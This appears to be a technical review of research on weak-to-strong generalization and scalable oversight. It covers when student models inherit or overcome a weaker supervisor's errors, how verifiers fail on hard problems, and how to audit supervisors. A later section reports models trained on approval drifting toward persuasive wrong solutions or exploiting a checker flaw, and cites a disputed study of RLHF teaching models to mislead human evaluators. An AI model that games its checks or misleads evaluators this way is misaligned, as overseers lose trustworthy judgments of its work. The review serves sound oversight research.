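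Much of the evidence comes from an experimental setting called *weak-to-strong generalization*, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A small language model supervises a larger one, the student, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), students such as GPT-4 consistently outperformed teachers such as a fine-tuned GPT-2. Later researchers have tried to explain when this happens and when it fails.

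### When systematic errors average out

Suppose a supervisor checks the formulas in a proof but skips the prose. The supervisor passes every correct proof, along with the 30% of incorrect proofs whose mistake is in the prose. None of the supervisor's errors are random, so for a student that sees every detail, they all lie in the reversed region.

Now give plenty of these labels to three students whose features all separate correct proofs from incorrect ones:

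- The first student's features contain nothing else. All incorrect proofs look alike to it, and the supervisor fails 70% of them, so it learns to fail them all and is always right.
- The second student's features also record whether the mistake is in the prose. It learns to pass those proofs, and so copies every one of the supervisor's errors.
- The third student's features record only whether a proof is wordy. Suppose 40% of incorrect proofs are wordy, and 60% of these have their mistake in the prose, compared with 10% of the rest. This student passes every wordy incorrect proof. It is wrong about 40% of incorrect proofs, which is worse than the supervisor.

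A partial clue to the cause of the errors can therefore do more harm than a complete one. Coarse summaries average out errors but limit accuracy. A pretrained student could avoid this trade-off if its features contain detailed information about correctness but don't reflect the supervisor's blind spots.

A student can use a problem's difficulty to predict the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor passes 10% of incorrect solutions to easy problems and 70% of incorrect solutions to hard ones. If a quarter of all incorrect solutions are to hard problems, the supervisor passes 25% of incorrect solutions overall. A student that can't tell easy problems from hard ones learns to fail every incorrect solution, but one that can tell them apart learns to pass the incorrect solutions to hard problems. A capable model probably has some feature related to difficulty, so we would have to hope that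 training makes little use of it.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes this effect for supervisors who give numerical scores and students that fit a linear formula to those scores. It splits the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express, which the student inherits, and a part that they can't express, which doesn't affect the student's error. In the basic case, the student's squared error is the inherited part plus a floor, the error the student would have even after training on true scores.

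In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one world and 6 in another. These numbers arise if the supervisor's error has one component of size 4 and another of size 1, and the floor is 2. A student that can express only the smaller component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can express only the larger has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

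If the floor is zero, the student's improvement over its supervisor equals the average squared difference between their scores, which the student can measure without trusted labels. But the supervisor's scores don't show whether the floor is zero. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical supervisor scores, where the part of the scores that the student can't express is part of the truth in one world and part of the supervisor's error in the other. Training on one of the supervisors lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Without trusted labels, any method for deciding whether training helps is wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

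A few trusted labels can be enough if they are needed only to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. With m supervisors, true labels of 0 or 1 and unlimited unlabelled problems, choosing the weights from n_T trusted labels adds at most (m − 1)/n_T to the squared error, however many features the student has. For five supervisors and 100 trusted labels, that is 0.04. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data.

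### When wrong labels have right neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider supervisors who always give the same label to the same item. If the features record everything, sign agreement then fails on every mislabelled item. Three other conditions take its place. Within each true class, the supervisor must be wrong less than half the time. The student must give most items the same answer as most of their neighbours, which might be paraphrases or items with similar features. And the mislabelled items must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition called *expansion*. For every sufficiently large set U of mislabelled items in a class, and some constant c, it requires

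(share of correctly labelled items that are neighbours of U) > c × (share of mislabelled items that are in U).

For example, suppose that c = 1, the student always treats neighbours alike, and the supervisor fails 80 of 100 incorrect proofs and passes the other 20. To copy 10 of the 20 mistakes, the student would also have to pass more than 40 of the 80 proofs that the supervisor rightly failed. It would gain 10 agreements with the supervisor and lose more than 40. A student that minimizes disagreements therefore fails all 100 proofs.

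More generally, if the supervisor mislabels a share q of a class, such a student gains nothing overall by copying the mistakes when c is at least q/(1 − q). This threshold is 0.25 in the example and rises to 1 as q approaches 1/2. Above 1/2 the condition can't hold, because the neighbours can't make up more than 100% of the correctly labelled items. Lang and colleagues' own bounds apply more broadly, since they only require the student to treat neighbours alike on average.

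Whether expansion helps also depends on the student. In Lang and colleagues' illustration, a simple rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only looks at which words occur can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more. A linear classifier with features from SentenceBERT, a language model that represents the meaning of sentences, becomes more accurate than the rule and also does reasonably well on texts that contain neither word. A supervisor could therefore leave some hard problems unlabelled, and the student might still learn them from labelled neighbours.

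Expansion fails where mistakes cluster. If a supervisor passes every solution that uses the same invalid shortcut, those solutions may have no correctly labelled neighbours. The same can happen if the neighbours of hard problems are mostly other hard problems. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion, but the condition depends on which labels are right, so checking it on hard problems requires trusted labels for those problems.

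### Inferring what the supervisor meant

So far, the student has trained directly on the supervisor's labels. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that this can waste what the student already knows. They assume that a pretrained model can respond according to several *latent concepts*, such as different personas, and that its average response to a question x is

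α₁f₁(x) + … + α_K f_K(x),

where f_k is its response under concept k and α_k is that concept's weight. The target is one of these concepts. More generally, their *convex-hull assumption* requires the target to be a weighted average of the f_k. The student then only has to change the weights and needs no new abilities.

The supervisor demonstrates the right concept, but imperfectly. In one experiment, a small model answered questions in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it kept to the style but incorrectly named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

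Training on such labels moves the student's responses from its original ones toward the supervisor's, and in this model both are biased. If the trained student gives weight w to the supervisor's responses, its expected squared error is at least

w² × (supervisor's squared bias) + (1 − w)² × (original student's squared bias).

If both squared biases are 0.4 and w is 1/2, the error is at least 0.2, however many labels there are. In Li and Cai's terms, the student can fully express the supervisor's errors, so nothing filters them out.

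Somerstep and colleagues propose an alternative called *refinement*, which puts some of the supervisor's labelled examples in the student's prompt, asks the student new questions, and trains the student on its own answers. The student takes the style from the examples and the facts from its own knowledge, so the refined answer names Paul Newman, still in the style of a pirate.

This works in their model because even flawed examples can identify the concept. They assume the student updates its weights by Bayes' rule and treats the examples as independent. The error from choosing the wrong concept then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−m·s²/(36σ²)), where m is the number of examples, σ² is the noise in the responses, and s measures how closely the supervisor's version matches the right concept. With σ² = 0.1, reducing the exponential by a factor of 100 takes about 26 examples when s = 0.8, and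 four times as many when s = 0.4.

They tested refinement on GPT-4o-mini, with Llama 2 7B as the pirate supervisor. Another model scored the answers to 100 questions from 1 to 10:

| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Supervisor trains an intermediate model, which trains the student | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Supervisor's answers mixed with the student's own | 7.9 | 2.4 |

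The last two rows adapt methods that Burns and colleagues recommended. Somerstep and colleagues also object to how Burns and colleagues measured success. They argue that the student should outperform both the supervisor and its own untrained version. In their mathematics experiments, training on the supervisor's labels often made GPT-3.5 Turbo substantially worse, while training on refined labels improved it.

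In their 2025 paper, which treats the problem as posterior drift, Somerstep and colleagues show that refinement and direct training both leave an error that more data does not remove. A refined answer comes from whichever concept the student infers from its prompt. If the student infers the wrong concept 10% of the time, 10% of the refined answers come from the wrong concept, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce that share. The guarantee in the 2024 paper avoids this by letting the number of examples in the prompt grow.

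They also describe an idealized procedure that does converge to the target. It estimates the student's concepts from the student's own output, and how often each concept should occur from the supervisor's labels. It then matches the two sets of concepts and combines the student's version of each with the supervisor's proportions. The target is identifiable if the concepts are distinct enough to separate when mixed together, and if the supervisor's version of each remains closer to its counterpart than to any other concept.

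The second condition replaces sign agreement, and it could fail on hard problems. A model trained on many people's mistakes may contain both "answer correctly" and "answer as this supervisor would" as concepts. The two concepts give the same answers on easy problems, but on hard ones the supervisor's labels fit the second concept better. A student that infers the concept from those labels would reproduce the supervisor's errors.

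### Learning hard features from easy problems

Oh and colleagues show how a student can become accurate on problems where its supervisor does no better than chance. Each item in their artificial data contains *easy signals*, *hard signals*, or both, and either kind reveals the right label. The supervisor, a linear network, can use only the easy signals, so it is right half the time on items with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

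The student learns the hard signals from items that have both easy and hard signals. The supervisor labels these items correctly because of the easy signal, and the student learns that the hard signal predicts the label too. It can then use the hard signal to label items that lack the easy one. For example, some proofs may contain both an obvious slip and a subtle error. The supervisor fails them because of the slip, but the student can learn from them what the subtle error looks like.

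In a simulation, 40% of items had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor was right on 85% of items, about what it should score by guessing on the hard-only ones. With 75 supervisor labels, the student did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000 it surpassed the supervisor, and with 20,000 it was almost always right early in training, but its accuracy fell as training continued. The student first learned the signals, which the correct labels supported, but later it also fitted the wrong labels. Theorems cover the early success, while the later decline was observed in experiments.

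In another test, the task was to tell whether pairs of handwritten digits were even or odd, with some digits made very faint. The gain was less clear:

| Supervisor labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The theory based on relative signal strength guarantees nothing on the hard-only items, where the supervisor is at chance. The student succeeds on them because the same hard signals also predict the correct label on other items, and because the supervisor's errors on hard-only items are balanced. In the simulation, the hard signal agreed with the supervisor's label on about 75% of the items that contained it. If the supervisor had been wrong on every hard-only item, agreement would have dropped to 50%, and the student could not have learned from the labels which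 way the hard signal points.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a related mechanism in which the student learns the task's easy features from its teacher and gets the hard features, which the teacher can't capture, from its own broader pretraining.

### When the mix of problems changes

A supervisor may also rely on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer, such as a desert background in pictures of camels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a teacher that learns from a small set of true labels and then labels a larger set for the student. Each set contains a minority group in which the clue is atypical.

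In the simplest version of their model, where the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited labels, the excess errors are proportional to

teacher: p + (t − ℓ)²·s, student: 1 + (u − ℓ)²·s.

Here ℓ, u and t are the minority's shares of the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data. p measures how complicated the teacher's representation is, and s measures how far apart the groups are. With p = 2, s = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if u is 0.4, the same as ℓ, but 2.8 if u is only 0.1.

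If the minority group consists of hard problems, a student could lose its advantage just because its training set has a different share of them than the teacher's. More labels wouldn't restore the advantage, and balancing the student's training set doesn't always help either. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four image datasets, balancing the student's data but not the teacher's reduced the student's gain.

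One proposed method retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a training objective that penalizes disagreement with a label less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements between 4.3% and 11.7% across the datasets. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, part of the benefit came from discarding minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's. If the minority consists of hard problems, the method would remove the problems on which we want the student to surpass its teacher.

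### Scoring the supervisor's labels

Another option is to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are right. In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi train a small neural network to do this from a weak teacher's internal activations. The network learns from problems with known answers. It then scores the teacher's labels on new problems, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

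In one test on multiple-choice questions, the teacher was right 43.1% of the time and the student began at 73.8%. Training on a random sample of the teacher's labels raised the student to 74.7%, and training on the selected labels raised it to 80.9%. Training on the same number of true labels raised it to 81.2%, so the selected labels produced about 96% of the gain from true labels.

A mathematics experiment is closer to the case where trusted labels exist only for easy problems. The network learned from MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored answers to the harder problems in Omni-MATH. The researchers then tested the student on AIME, a difficult American competition where the teacher solved only 4.3% of the problems. The teacher's selected labels raised the student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for true labels. But a random selection gave 26.0%, and only 69% of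 the selected labels were right.

The method can also build a chain in which each trained student becomes the next teacher. The last student in such a chain solved 48.2% of chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the weakest teacher and about 40% when it learned from the same number of puzzles with their official answers. This is partly because some of the selected moves were better than the official ones.

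The network estimates the accuracy a(x) and discards problems where it is low. The selected chess puzzles were easier than average, but this didn't explain the larger students' gains, because those students did not improve when trained on randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty. Discarding hard problems still leaves the student with few of them to learn from. The scores also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method can't be used with a human supervisor, because it reads the teacher's internal activations.

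### Modelling what the supervisor believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach. They describe the distortion explicitly and then invert it. Suppose an evaluator scores pieces of computer code by adding up the values of their features:

score = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes feature i is present) × (value of feature i).

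The true evaluation applies the evaluator's values to the features that are actually present. If we know those features and the ones the evaluator believes are present, we can work out the values from the scores and then apply them to the actual features.

For example, suppose a valid piece of code scores 1 and an otherwise identical piece with a visible security flaw scores −3, so the flaw is worth −4. If the evaluator misses a flaw in another piece and gives it a score of 1, we can correct the score to −3. But if the evaluator never notices flaws, no score depends on their value, and a student could conclude that flaws are desirable without contradicting any of the feedback.

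Lang and Forré prove that the scores identify the true evaluation exactly when every change in the values that preserves all the scores also preserves all the true evaluations. This holds if every item's real features are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the scored items. Prior knowledge about the values, such as that two features have opposite values, can fill some gaps. The scores can therefore identify the true evaluation even if the evaluator misses a kind of error on every hard problem, as long as they notice it on some easy ones and the student can recognise it on both.

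The same idea applies to the supervisor who checks 20 random lines of a proof. If we know that they check proofs this way, and that each incorrect proof has one bad line, we can calculate the right threshold for each length of proof without trusted labels.

We rarely know a supervisor's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré therefore allow a *covering* model, which can reproduce every combination of scores and true evaluations that the exact model allows, and possibly others. If the scores fit only one evaluation under the covering model, that evaluation is correct. They suggest building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the supervisor's real beliefs, but it can also allow more than one evaluation for the same scores.

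## Do real supervisors' errors have the required shape?

Few researchers have measured whether the answer a supervisor is more likely to give is right on nearly every problem. Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs in ten categories that people had labelled. In the worst set of labels, 40.21% are wrong.

The relative signal strength r is the fraction of the true signal that remains in the supervisor's labels. Calculating it requires both η_S and η_T for each photograph, and a single label isn't enough to determine either. Zhu and colleagues therefore fitted two linear classifiers to features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They estimated η_S with the probabilities from the classifier fitted to the human labels, and η_T with those from the classifier fitted to the correct labels.

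By this estimate, r is zero for at most about 4% of the photographs, though that figure is a conjecture. The share with r below κ also stays under a curve of the form ε + C·κ^ρ, as the theorem on learning rates assumes. The classifier trained on the human labels was right on 95.71% of new photographs. One specialised method for noisy labels reached 96.34%, so ignoring the errors reduced accuracy very little.

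The 4% and the 95.71% are nearly the same measurement. The estimate of r is zero wherever the two classifiers prefer different labels. The classifier trained on human labels errs on 4.29% of photographs and the other classifier presumably errs on very few, so they should disagree on roughly 4%. The result could still have been much worse if people had always mislabelled the same recognisable 40% of photographs, because the classifier trained on their labels would have learned those mistakes.

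However, people's errors in labeling photographs are a poor guide to their errors in judging hard reasoning. Almost anyone who looks carefully can recognize a frog, so when one person mislabels it, the next will probably get it right. But every supervisor may miss a hidden error in a long proof. A solution may also come from a writer who wants it to pass, whereas the photographs weren't taken to mislead anyone. Finally, the estimate of η_T relied on a large set of correct labels, which we lack for hard problems.

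### People on questions beyond their expertise

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing would get 25% right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, after more than half an hour on each question with access to the web. Experts got 65%, or 74% if we leave out questions where they later recognised a flaw.

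The same 34% average can come from very different signals. If 34% of people answer each question correctly and the rest split evenly among the wrong options, each wrong option gets 22% and r is 0.12 throughout, which is weak but enough to learn from. But people who know the answer to 12% of the questions and guess on the rest also average 34%, and then r is zero on 88% of the questions. If more people choose one wrong option than the right one, the question is in the reversed region.

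The hardest part of the set, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This doesn't show that non-experts prefer a particular wrong answer, since their mistakes could be spread over three options. The selection also favours questions on which the non-experts were unlucky, so we can't use Diamond to estimate how common reversals are.

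### Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers

For supervisors who mark solutions, we need to know how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Most published figures are for automatic supervisors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of programs and AI models that check a language model's answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge 200 answers to questions about videos and compared its verdicts with a human consensus. The last two rows of the table follow from their counts.

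| Supervisor | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| AI verifier, same mathematics problems | 84% | 34% | 50 points |
| AceMath-7B-RM, an AI model that scores solutions | 61% | 2% | 59 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after two "accept" and two "reject" examples | 63% | 46% | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after three "accept" examples and one "reject" | 94% | 76% | 18 points |

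On average, the first four supervisors accept most right answers and reject most wrong ones, though individual problems may still be in the reversed region. In the last row, the judge accepts three-quarters of the wrong answers, so it is usually wrong about them. Its overall accuracy is still higher than in the row above (63.5% versus 59%) because it now accepts nearly all the right answers, so someone comparing only accuracy would prefer it.

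The examples the judge read before its task mostly affected how readily it accepted. The difference between the two rates ranged from 17 to 36 points over the other three sets of examples, so the lopsided set may also have weakened the signal. Three "reject" examples and one "accept" did not make the judge stricter than the human consensus. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to such judges' existing tendency to accept, and cite earlier work in which AI judges rejected fewer than 25% of invalid outputs.

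Other supervisors err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions, often because the answer has an unexpected form. Where the figure is below 50%, a student would learn to reject right answers.

### What happens as problems get harder

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come closest to measuring an accuracy curve. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model mark solutions from all 15 without seeing the right answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models failed to solve it. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

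The verifiers recognised right solutions less often as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers wrongly rejected 0.6% of right solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. Accuracy on right solutions therefore fell from 99% to 51%, almost to the edge of the reversed region. Zhou and colleagues explain this partly by the verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, because their own answers to hard problems were often wrong.

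For wrong solutions, difficulty made no consistent difference, at least for models that don't reason at length before answering. Which model wrote the solution mattered more. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

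So difficulty alone doesn't determine this supervisor's accuracy, and a link function measured on one model's solutions may not fit another's. The supervisor also accepts 83% of the strong model's wrong solutions, which puts most of them in the reversed region. A threshold learned from trusted labels could still help, because the verifiers accepted nearly all right solutions by strong models. If the supervisor accepts 100% of right solutions and 83% of wrong ones, the correct threshold is 91.5% and the link function's slope is 0.17. At that slope, a million verdicts count as about 29,000 trusted labels.

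On hard reasoning questions with few options, the verifiers' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong solutions, was worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a verifier solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the solution's. If it never finds the right answer, it accepts no right solutions. With three options, its wrong answer matches a wrong solution about half the time, so it accepts about half of the wrong solutions. The link function then falls instead of rising, and no threshold can correct this.

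Let a be the probability that the verifier chooses the right answer, and c the probability that it chooses the most common wrong answer. It accepts right solutions with probability a and solutions with that wrong answer with probability c, so it favours those wrong solutions whenever c exceeds a. If the verifier and the student share a misconception, c can exceed a even when the verifier is right much more often than chance.

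### Which errors can a link function express?

Chew and colleagues, whose framework separates the item's difficulty from the annotator's habits and circumstances, write the log-odds of a correct label as a sum:

log-odds = baseline for the item + difficulty + annotator's tendency + passing circumstances.

They fitted models of this kind to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had reviewed the labels two months later. The typical probability of an error was 18% (odds of 0.22). Their estimates imply that it rises to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone, and to 22% for a round of labelling one standard deviation worse.

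A single link function can express an item's difficulty when the hard items are near-ties, but generally not when the errors on them are hidden.

Annotators' tendencies are easier to accommodate. If each problem goes to a random annotator and each annotator has an increasing link function, the average of those functions is also increasing. If annotators are generally strict, the point where η_S crosses 1/2 moves, which changing the threshold can correct. But if the most lenient annotators get the hardest problems, the average link function changes with difficulty, so no single function fits all the problems.

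Errors from tiredness and distraction fit the model if they are unrelated to the problem being marked, because they then act like label flips at a constant rate. This condition fails if a supervisor marks the hard problems last, when tired.

The framework also allows annotators to hold different but defensible views of the right label. If the target is the view of a randomly chosen expert, this variation belongs in η_T and needs no link function. The variation mattered a great deal for the sentence pairs. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between annotators became large.

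However, this study can't detect mistakes that most annotators share. In the first analysis, an error is a departure from the annotators' consensus, so if nearly all of them misread a sentence, the misreading becomes the correct label. Finding a reversed region requires correct labels from a source other than that consensus.

### When the student learns what gets approved

So far, the student has learned to predict the supervisor's labels, but developers also train models to produce solutions that a supervisor accepts. In one common method, the student writes several solutions to the same problem, the supervisor scores them, and training makes the solutions with above-average scores more likely.

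Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified model of this process. Let p be the share of the student's solutions that are wrong, and J the supervisor's acceptance rate for right solutions minus that for wrong ones. Then p changes at a rate proportional to

−J·p²(1 − p)²/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If J is positive, p shrinks toward zero, however small J is. If J is negative, wrong solutions take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

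This condition is weaker than sign agreement. The earlier supervisor, who passes 90% of correct hard solutions and 70% of incorrect ones, misleads a student that copies the likelier verdict. But this supervisor still meets the condition, with J = 0.2, so a student trained on the supervisor's approval learns to write correct solutions. Leniency toward all solutions cancels out because it also raises the average mark.

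But J depends on which wrong solutions the student writes, and training changes that. Imagine that 30% of a student's solutions to a hard problem are right, 69% contain an ordinary mistake and 1% are wrong but persuasive. The supervisor accepts 90% of the right solutions, 20% of those with ordinary mistakes and 95% of the persuasive ones. In each round, we keep the accepted solutions and train the student to reproduce their mix:

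| Rounds of training | Student's solutions that are right | Wrong solutions that the supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21% |
| 3 | 94% | 66% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 63 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 12% | 95% |

Before training, J is 0.69 and the supervisor looks excellent. By round 10, the only wrong solutions left are persuasive ones, and J is −0.05. The supervisor has not changed. If x recorded everything about a solution, η_S(x) would not have changed either, and only the mix of solutions would have shifted. But an accuracy curve a(h) averages over all solutions at each level of difficulty, so the curve measured before training is wrong afterwards.

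Experiments show both slow learning and collapse. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the marks on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The harm depended more on whether the model could find and reproduce the error than on how often the checker erred at the start.

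Weak supervision doesn't always get worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training three families of models against programming tests that miss some bugs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. The averages did not show this concentration.

Evidence about people is older and disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They then trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often. The rate rose from 41% to 65% in one passage experiment, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. On the passages, most verdicts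 on wrong answers were therefore right before the training and wrong after it.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the results no longer supported the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original figures still show that people under time pressure can accept most of the wrong answers they are shown, but they don't show that ordinary training leads to this.

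### How to test a supervisor

A team can check these conditions with an audit:

1. Divide the problems into bands of difficulty, using a score that doesn't depend on the supervisor's labels.
2. In each band, draw a random sample of the solutions that the supervisor has to mark. A panel that can't see the supervisor's marks decides which are right.
3. Calculate the supervisor's acceptance rates for right and for wrong solutions separately.
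4. Estimate the signal strength and the reversed share from these rates.

Suppose the panel finds 100 right and 100 wrong solutions in the hardest band, and the supervisor accepted 80 of the right ones and 65 of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is 57.5%, which looks tolerable. If solutions within each group are alike, r is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, because the supervisor rejects fewer than half of the wrong ones. The acceptance rates differ by 15 points, with a standard error of about 6, so a threshold between the two rates could probably correct the verdicts.

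The reversed share is harder to determine if the solutions within a group differ. If a share s of the wrong solutions pass more than half the time, the average acceptance rate can be at most s + (1 − s)/2. An average of 65% therefore implies that s is at least 30%, but it could be as high as 100%. Marking each solution twice, independently, narrows this down. If every wrong solution has a 65% chance of passing, both marks will be "correct" 42% of the time. If 65% of them always pass and the rest never do, both marks will be "correct" 65% of the time. Chew and colleagues likewise recommend repeated judgments, and having several annotators label the same items, to separate the sources of error.

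How many problems does an audit need? To distinguish an accuracy of 45% from 50% in one band, with a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

audited problems. The first two numbers come from the 5% and the 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result at an accuracy of 50%. An accuracy of 40% takes 196 problems and one of 30% only 49, but 48% takes 4,900. Reversals close to 50% are the most expensive to detect.

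Testing right and wrong solutions separately takes 784 of each in each band. If only a tenth of the solutions in a band are right, the panel has to check about 7,840 to find enough of them. Five bands require ten such tests, and at least one has a 40% chance of showing a false difference even if the supervisor is right exactly 50% of the time in every band. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 1,330 solutions per test.

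The supervisor's verdicts on solutions outside a small audit can make the audit more informative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few solutions that have both human and AI verdicts with many that have only the AI's. The method requires the AI's overall acceptance rate to equal the average of its rates for right and wrong solutions, weighted by how common each kind is, and keeps each rate within a range that the audit makes plausible. If the supervisor accepted 16 of 20 right solutions, for example, a 75% range is about 67% to 87%. A version that estimates separate rates for groups of problems had up to about 30% lower squared error than the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. It grouped problems by the AI's confidence, but bands of difficulty would also work.

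The panel makes mistakes too, as the experts on GPQA did. If the panel is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's, a supervisor with 30% accuracy agrees with it 38% of the time. The supervisor then appears closer to chance than it is, and detecting the reversal takes nearly three times as many problems. Mistakes that the panel and supervisor share are worse, because they count as agreement and can hide the reversal completely.

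If the student trains on the supervisor's approval, one audit isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the student's own solutions at the start and end of training, and probing AI judges with inputs designed to fool them. Later audits can take a lot of work. In the example with persuasive solutions, only about 5% of the student's solutions are wrong after ten rounds, so the panel has to check about 1,850 to find 100 wrong ones.

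### Bands that nobody can audit

For the hardest problems, there may be no panel that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of these problems can still be checked mechanically, since the proof-checking program Lean can verify a proof that no person could check by hand. But as Gupta and Joshi note, this shows only that the proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Problems with formal proofs are also not a random sample of the hardest problems, so a supervisor may do better or worse on the rest.

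Another option is to plant errors in solutions known to be right and count how many the supervisor catches, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. AceMath-7B-RM's low false acceptance rate of 2% was measured on artificially corrupted solutions, so it may not hold for mistakes that a strong model makes on its own.

A team can also study a weaker supervisor on problems that experts can judge, as GPQA does with people from outside the field. This can show how supervisors err on problems that are too hard for them, for example whether they guess or favor the same wrong answer. Applying the result to experts assumes that experts err in the same way on problems that are too hard for them.

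Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to count the whole band as reversed. If the band contains 10% of all problems, a student that learns the supervisor's likelier verdicts may err on all of them, raising its error rate by as much as 10 percentage points. Even an excellent audit of the other 90% doesn't reduce that figure.
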